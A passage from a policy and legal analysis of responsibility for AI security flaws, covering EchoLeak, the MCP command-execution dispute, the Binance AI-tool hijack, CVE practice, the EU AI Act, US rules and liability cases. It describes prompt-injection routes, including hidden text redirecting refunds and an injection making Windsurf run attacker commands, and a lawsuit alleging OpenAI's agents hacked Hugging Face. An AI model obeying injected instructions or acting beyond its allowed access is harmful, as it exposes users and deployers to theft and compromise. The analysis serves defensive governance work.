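Microsoft treated EchoLeak as its own responsibility, which seems inconsistent with the company's general position that customers remain accountable for mitigating prompt injection.

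Microsoft knew about the flaw for about five months before its customers did. An earlier warning might have persuaded some customers to switch Copilot off, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw. Withholding a warning is easier to justify when only the vendor can fix the flaw and nobody appears to be exploiting it. Microsoft would have had a weaker case if customers could have protected themselves by changing a setting.

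### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and Google have adopted it.

An AI application connects to a tool through a small program called an MCP server. In one common set-up, the application starts this program on the same computer, using a command from a configuration file. Anthropic's software development kits pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server, so anyone who can change the configuration can make the computer run a different command.

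OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The company had run commands on six live platforms and gotten a malicious test entry into nine of the eleven MCP directories it tried. It estimated that up to 200,000 running copies were vulnerable, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The 150 million in the title is the number of downloads, not vulnerable computers.

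OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design, and Anthropic declined. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". OX is the source for the fuller version of Anthropic's position, that the design is a secure default and developers must check the input.

Other developers gave similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing approach to agent security, collects several from OX's report. LangChain said checking untrusted input was the application author's responsibility, and Cursor said a user had to approve any change to the configuration. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also lists projects from Amazon and NVIDIA as having rejected its findings. The blogger sees this agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats, but it could equally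 mean that the design is ordinary.

Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, argues that MCP's practice of running commands from configuration files is ordinary, since many standard programming tools do the same, including Git, npm and Jupyter. Hirschberg, the technology chief of another security company, accepts that OX found real flaws in products built on MCP. But he argues that the flaw arises when a product lets an untrusted person supply the command, not from running the command itself. MCP applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor also ask the user to approve each server, which is more protection than some of the older tools offer.

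This comparison is a good reply to the claim that MCP is uniquely dangerous, but a weaker defence of the default, because it could also mean that the older tools need better protection. Hirschberg partly concedes this. Those tools rely on a person reviewing the file before the computer acts on it, but an AI agent can rewrite the file after reading a malicious web page. MCP's designers had more reason than Git's to expect this, since they were building for AI.

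OX found that a prompt injection could make the coding tool Windsurf change its MCP configuration and run an attacker's command without the user's approval. The other coding tools OX tested required at least one approval, though OX notes that a user may approve the change without understanding it.

OX's evidence also weakens the argument that developers can simply check the input. Flowise, which makes software for building agents, allowed only certain commands, and OX got around the restriction by misusing one of them. But one of OX's four proposals to Anthropic was to block risky commands by default, and a simple list of blocked commands might fail in a similar way. The proposal to start only servers described in an approved manifest looks stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing which commands are dangerous.

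The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists input-checking failures and trust-boundary design failures as separate categories. OX's findings involve both. A developer who lets strangers edit the configuration has made a mistake, and the people who designed the default made that mistake more harmful.

It is also less clear than OX suggests who should be asked to change the default. Since the donation, the Model Context Protocol project has had its own security group, which sends questions about isolating local servers to one working group and questions about shared security defaults to the maintainers of the software development kits. The project's *Security Policy* still says that this type of connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever runs the server.

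### Binance's own AI tool

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism, reporting on Binance's investigation, described months of preparation that included fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the attackers could have done the rest without AI.

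Because the tool was in-house, Binance was responsible for deciding what the tool could access. If the hijacking was a prompt injection and another company had supplied the model, that company might share responsibility for the model's vulnerability to it. If the hackers instead used the tool through a stolen employee account, even a model that resisted every prompt injection might have followed their instructions. A firm limit on what the tool could do would have helped in both cases.

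Segal's argument is also a reason not to blame the whole loss on AI. Attackers who spend months on sham interviews might have found another way in without the tool.

### Cause, cost and warning

These disputes conflate three questions that often have different answers: who caused a flaw, who can reduce the risk most cheaply, and who should warn the people at risk.

| Case | Who caused the flaw | Who can reduce the risk most cheaply | Who should warn whom |
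|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects a refund | The AI company (a model that can be fooled) and the retailer (an unrestricted payment function) | The retailer, by limiting refunds to the original card | The AI company should tell the retailer how often such attacks work |
| A jailbreak produces instructions for a poison | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company should tell businesses that use the model |
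| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft should tell its customers |
| The MCP default | MCP's designers, and developers who let strangers change the configuration | Disputed | The MCP project should tell developers, who should tell their users |
| Binance's AI tool | Binance, for the tool's access | Binance | Binance should tell its customers |

OX's main argument is that Anthropic should change the default because Anthropic designed it. Defenders of MCP argue that the default isn't a flaw because developers can check the input. Neither conclusion follows, because the party that caused a risk isn't always the one that can most easily reduce it, and a risk that developers can avoid may still come from a bad default.

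The cheapest remedy for MCP depends on how many working systems a change would break. Suppose all 200,000 copies in OX's estimate are vulnerable and each takes an hour to secure. Fixing them one by one would take 200,000 hours. Suppose that changing the software kits would take only 5,000 hours, but would break one copy in ten, and that each broken copy would need ten hours of repair. The total would be

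5,000 + 20,000 × 10 = 205,000 hours,

so the central fix would save nothing.

OX also proposed a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on for riskier configurations. If this let the owner of a broken copy restore it in six minutes, the total would fall to 7,000 hours. The hours are invented, but they show why a safer default with an easy exception is attractive. A central change would also protect people who would never have spent the hour. But some developers would switch on dangerous mode without thinking. OX's claim that a central fix would protect everyone instantly is also too strong, since many products would first have to install the new version.

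The duty to warn is easier to assign. It should fall on whoever knows about the risk and can reach the people exposed to it, even if someone else has to make the repair. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated its security documentation after OX's first report to advise caution with this type of connection. The blogger dismisses this as a change of wording. The warning has some value for developers, but someone using a finished product built on MCP is unlikely to read it.

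### Giving a model weakness a number

Security teams track flaws by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Each number identifies one flaw, and its public record normally lists the affected product and versions, so customers can check whether their software needs an update.

EchoLeak fits this system better than most AI flaws do, but not perfectly. Its record in the GCVE database (2025) shows that Microsoft itself assigned the number, CVE-2025-32711. The record marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and gives no version number, because customers don't install the affected software. Customers therefore can't check for the fix and have to trust Microsoft's word that it worked.

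The severity scores also differ. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5, or high. The lower score rests on the assumptions that the flaw exposes data without altering any and that its effects stay within the vulnerable component. Those assumptions are debatable for an assistant that reads across a company's emails and files.

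In the MCP dispute, individual products such as LiteLLM and Windsurf received CVE numbers, but the shared design has none. LangFlow, another tool for building agents, had no number in OX's advisory, even though OX rated its flaw critical and listed every version as affected. A company that searched only for CVE numbers would miss this flaw. OX's summary also gives two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, the same number, while its advisory gives them different ones.

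A weakness in a model is even harder to number. Suppose a model follows hidden instructions in 1% of attempts. An automated attacker could produce thousands of numbers if every wording that works got its own. With a single number for the whole weakness, nobody could say when to close it, because retraining might reduce the rate to 0.2% but never to zero. The number could also be assigned to the wrong model, as might have happened when Opus 4.8 answered requests meant for Fable 5.1.

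It would be more practical to assign a CVE identifier to the route an attack takes through a product to cause harm, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The vendor can close that route, and a tester can check whether it is still open. For the weakness in the model, the provider could publish a dated attack success rate, describe the test and the safeguards in place during it, and notify customers when the rate rises.

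## What law and contracts assign to each party

Unless a law or contract gives the retailer or its model provider the duty to prevent a fraudulent refund, the two could keep disputing who is responsible for it. Voluntary frameworks such as SAIF can't impose that duty by themselves, but a law or contract can make them binding.

### How a voluntary framework gains force

A statute can give a framework legal weight by citing it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Act doesn't require anyone to use the profile.

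Regulators can also accept compliance with a document as evidence that a company is obeying the law. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

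A large buyer can have a similar effect without any new law. If a government department accepts bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard is compulsory for everyone who wants the work.

Courts can use a framework to judge whether a company took reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is careless if

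*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose thieves send the refund agent 10,000 emails a year, 1% of them work, and each successful one costs the retailer $40. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. If limiting refunds to the original card would prevent 95% of that loss and cost $1,000 a year, the retailer should have done it. SAIF could matter here because it recommends limits on what agents can do, which would make it hard for the retailer to claim that the precaution was unknown.

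Following a framework wouldn't be a complete defence, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless.

### The EU's duties for models and systems

According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than usual, to include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. The retailer is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its refund agent, while the AI company is the provider of the model.

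Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this roughly as a risk from the most capable models that could affect public health, safety, security or rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 15 covers AI systems with high-risk uses, whatever model they run on.

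| | Article 55 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The model's provider | The system's provider |
| Attacks | Adversarial testing, and adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Resilience against outsiders who try to change the system's use, outputs or performance |
| Harm without an attacker | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Appropriate accuracy, and resilience to errors and faults |
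| Incidents | Reports to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Covered by other articles |
| Maximum attack success rate | None | None |

The European Commission's *Recital 114* explains that a model provider's duties apply whether it supplies the model alone or embedded in a system or product.

Neither article covers the refund theft. The retailer's model may well be powerful enough for Article 55, but the theft of a few refunds isn't a systemic risk, and the cybersecurity duty protects the model itself from attack. The agent isn't a high-risk system either. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, and handling refunds for late parcels isn't similar to these. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit, Article 15 would probably apply to it.

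Even for a high-risk system, the European Commission's *Article 15* leaves some doubt about which attackers it covers. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which clearly include a thief who sends an email with hidden instructions. A paying customer who jailbreaks the model is harder to classify, because the customer has permission to use the system, though not in that way.

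The retailer's one clear duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. This requirement helps the retailer choose safeguards but doesn't entitle it to an attack success rate for refund emails.

### What the code of practice adds

As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It directs providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose chapter on safety and security turns Article 55 into ten commitments. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, assesses its models against that framework, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and reports to the AI Office. Developers already took most of these steps under their own frontier safety frameworks, and they still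 set many of the thresholds.

Under Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't follow the code have to show the Commission another adequate method. But according to the Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so signing the code is useful but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

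One of the commitments covers responsibility, but only within the provider. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that a provider must assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe these assignments in its framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

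This is more detail than Google DeepMind provides in its public framework, which refers to an unnamed "governance function", although companies can give the AI Office unpublished details. It should help a regulator find the manager who accepted a risk, but it doesn't specify which of the retailer's own problems the AI company will deal with.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response.

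Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Voluntary frameworks have the same problem, but here the Commission, unlike a customer, can demand more evidence and impose a fine.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, transfers duties along the supply chain for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

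For example, a shop might buy a customer service agent from a software company and start using it to decide who can pay in instalments. The shop would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing any code, and would then have to meet Article 15. Contracts matter most when a company only changes the name on the product, because in that case the Act expressly allows agreements that leave the duties with someone else.

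Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* summarises the original provider's duty to cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information. The original provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that customers mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the software company's terms could therefore leave the shop with all the duties and no help. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. CoSAI recommends something similar for every boundary between companies, but Article 25 makes it compulsory only for high-risk systems.

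Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third as much computing power as training the original. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on 100,000 old emails of 500 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

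6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^20 operations.

If the original training took 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, roughly 110,000 times what the retailer used. An ordinary business will almost never become a model's provider by fine-tuning it.

The rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a company could train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests and still stay far below the threshold.

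Most companies that build on a model don't change its parameters. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The retailer is an integrator because it connected a rented model to a payment function, so the rule on modified models doesn't apply to it.

### What the timetable leaves uncovered

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The EU signed this amendment on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

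| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
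| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The retailer's customers must already be told that an agent is reading their emails, though this disclosure doesn't prevent theft.

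For 16 months, the Commission can enforce the rules for models while the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems don't yet apply. If a bank builds a loan agent on a powerful model, the Commission can fine the model's provider in early 2027 for neglecting systemic risks, but Article 15 won't require the agent to resist hidden instructions in a loan application until that December. Article 25's rules on handing over information are also delayed because they are in the same chapter as Article 15. Banking and data protection law still apply, but neither was written with prompt injection in mind.

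The EU AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules for them take effect, until someone significantly changes their design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates. A company with an unfinished loan agent therefore has a reason to release it in November 2027, before the rules apply, instead of January 2028.

### The late cybersecurity standard

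Missing standards were one reason for the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC then tried to speed up their work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which they can skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation goes well, leaving any comments for the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but the first version may contain mistakes that people have already pointed out. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the organisations develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

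By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was finished. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft. Its public consultation closed on 15 July 2026, according to its entry from the German standards institute DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

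CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It covers the attacks that the Act names, such as data poisoning, and adds threats specific to generative AI. Its definition of direct prompt injection seems broad enough to include a jailbreak by a paying customer.

The draft also has clauses on how much testers should assume an attacker knows and on acceptance criteria for tests, both of which SAIF leaves open. The standard is still unlikely to set a single maximum attack success rate, because it has to work for everything from exam scoring to critical infrastructure. The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation, so two companies could meet the standard with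 quite different protection.

### Measures in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The table lists some of the main measures and shows whether each applies to a model or to its use.

| Measure | What it acts on | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Powerful models and how their developers manage them | Yes |
| June 2026 executive order | Models with strong hacking abilities, before release | No |
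| June 2026 export-control action | Two Anthropic models | Yes |
| September 2026 accord | Developers' controls on powerful models | No |
| Federal purchasing rules | The government's own use of language models | Yes, for agencies, and for suppliers through their contracts |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. They must also describe how they have incorporated national and international standards and industry best practices.

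The most direct legal link between general frameworks and a developer's own rules is probably the requirement that a developer explain how it uses a document such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The link is loose because a developer can meet this requirement truthfully while using very little of the document.

SB 53 has more effect on the developer's own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still change the framework but must publish any material change and the reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, much like a system card, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law mainly addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, far more harm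 than a fraudulent refund would cause.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws such as these into federal law. Federal action has so far been less systematic.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline asked for 90 days. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A model that is easy to hijack but bad at carrying out cyberattacks wouldn't qualify, although it could be a greater danger to the retailer.

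The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Customers can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how they use it. A retailer whose agent depended on one of the withdrawn models would have needed a replacement and new tests almost immediately.

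In September, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI among those represented. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings. They also agreed to set up internal teams to fix problems and to meet regularly to develop standards, according to *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

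President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. An auditor could still be useful, especially one who can publish bad results. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later, and existing audits would make such a law easier to write.

Federal purchasing rules come closest to making system cards compulsory. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers of language models for an acceptable use policy, model or system cards, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. It did this because an earlier order said federal AI should be truthful and ideologically neutral. The rules require a card but don't set a security result that the model must meet, so an agency could still buy a model whose card shows poor resistance to prompt injection.

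Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" may cause some confusion. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing contracts stay as they are, but it expects new requests for bids to use the new term. Suppliers will then have to match those requests to certificates and standards that refer to AI.

### What contracts leave to the customer

For the retailer, the contract with its model provider may matter more than any of these laws. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2025 made customers responsible for checking whether the model's output suited their purpose. The companies supplied their services "as is" and mostly limited their liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but neither made a comparable promise about prompt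 injection.

Suppose the retailer pays $3,000 a month for its model, and a thief obtains 2,000 refunds of $40 each. The retailer loses $80,000 and could recover at most $36,000 under such terms. It would probably recover nothing, because it would first have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and "as is" terms contain few promises.

A provider that charges a fraction of a cent to process an email can't sensibly insure every payment that a customer connects to it. Customers could more realistically ask for accurate test results and the notice of model changes that Chuvala recommends. A large customer might get these in writing, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another supplier.

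### The Air Canada ruling

A contract between two companies doesn't bind the customers of either. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

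The tribunal held the deployer liable, but Moffatt had sued only the airline, so the tribunal never considered whether the chatbot's maker should share the cost. It also didn't use an AI framework to decide what reasonable care required. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that many would probably agree. If the refund agent sent a customer's money to a thief, the customer could similarly argue that the retailer still owed the refund, regardless of its contract with the AI company.

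### How much the law settles

Regulation mostly repeats the division in the frameworks. The AI Act and SB 53 make developers deal with severe risks from powerful models, while the Act's rules for systems depend on a short list of sensitive uses. Ordinary losses from a business agent, such as a stolen refund, fall outside both sets of rules, much as they fall between SAIF and Google DeepMind's framework. The law adds penalties and a regulator that can demand answers, but mainly for much larger harms.

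Liability law also covers ordinary losses, but it works case by case. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, observes that liability is hard to divide between developers and deployers without concrete rules. Anthropic warned investors in its share sale prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", so even a model provider with good lawyers doesn't know what it could be liable for.

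California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that someone else was more at fault, so the retailer and the AI company could each blame the other.

A lawsuit against OpenAI may show when courts will hold a company responsible for what its autonomous agents do. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California computer crime law when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The case will be less helpful for deciding how to divide responsibility between a provider and a customer, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

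The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives consumers more protection. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of the product or the maker of a defective component without proving carelessness, and a model could be such a component. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost data, but not a company's financial losses. If a thief empties the retailer's refund account, the retailer will still have to rely on its contract.
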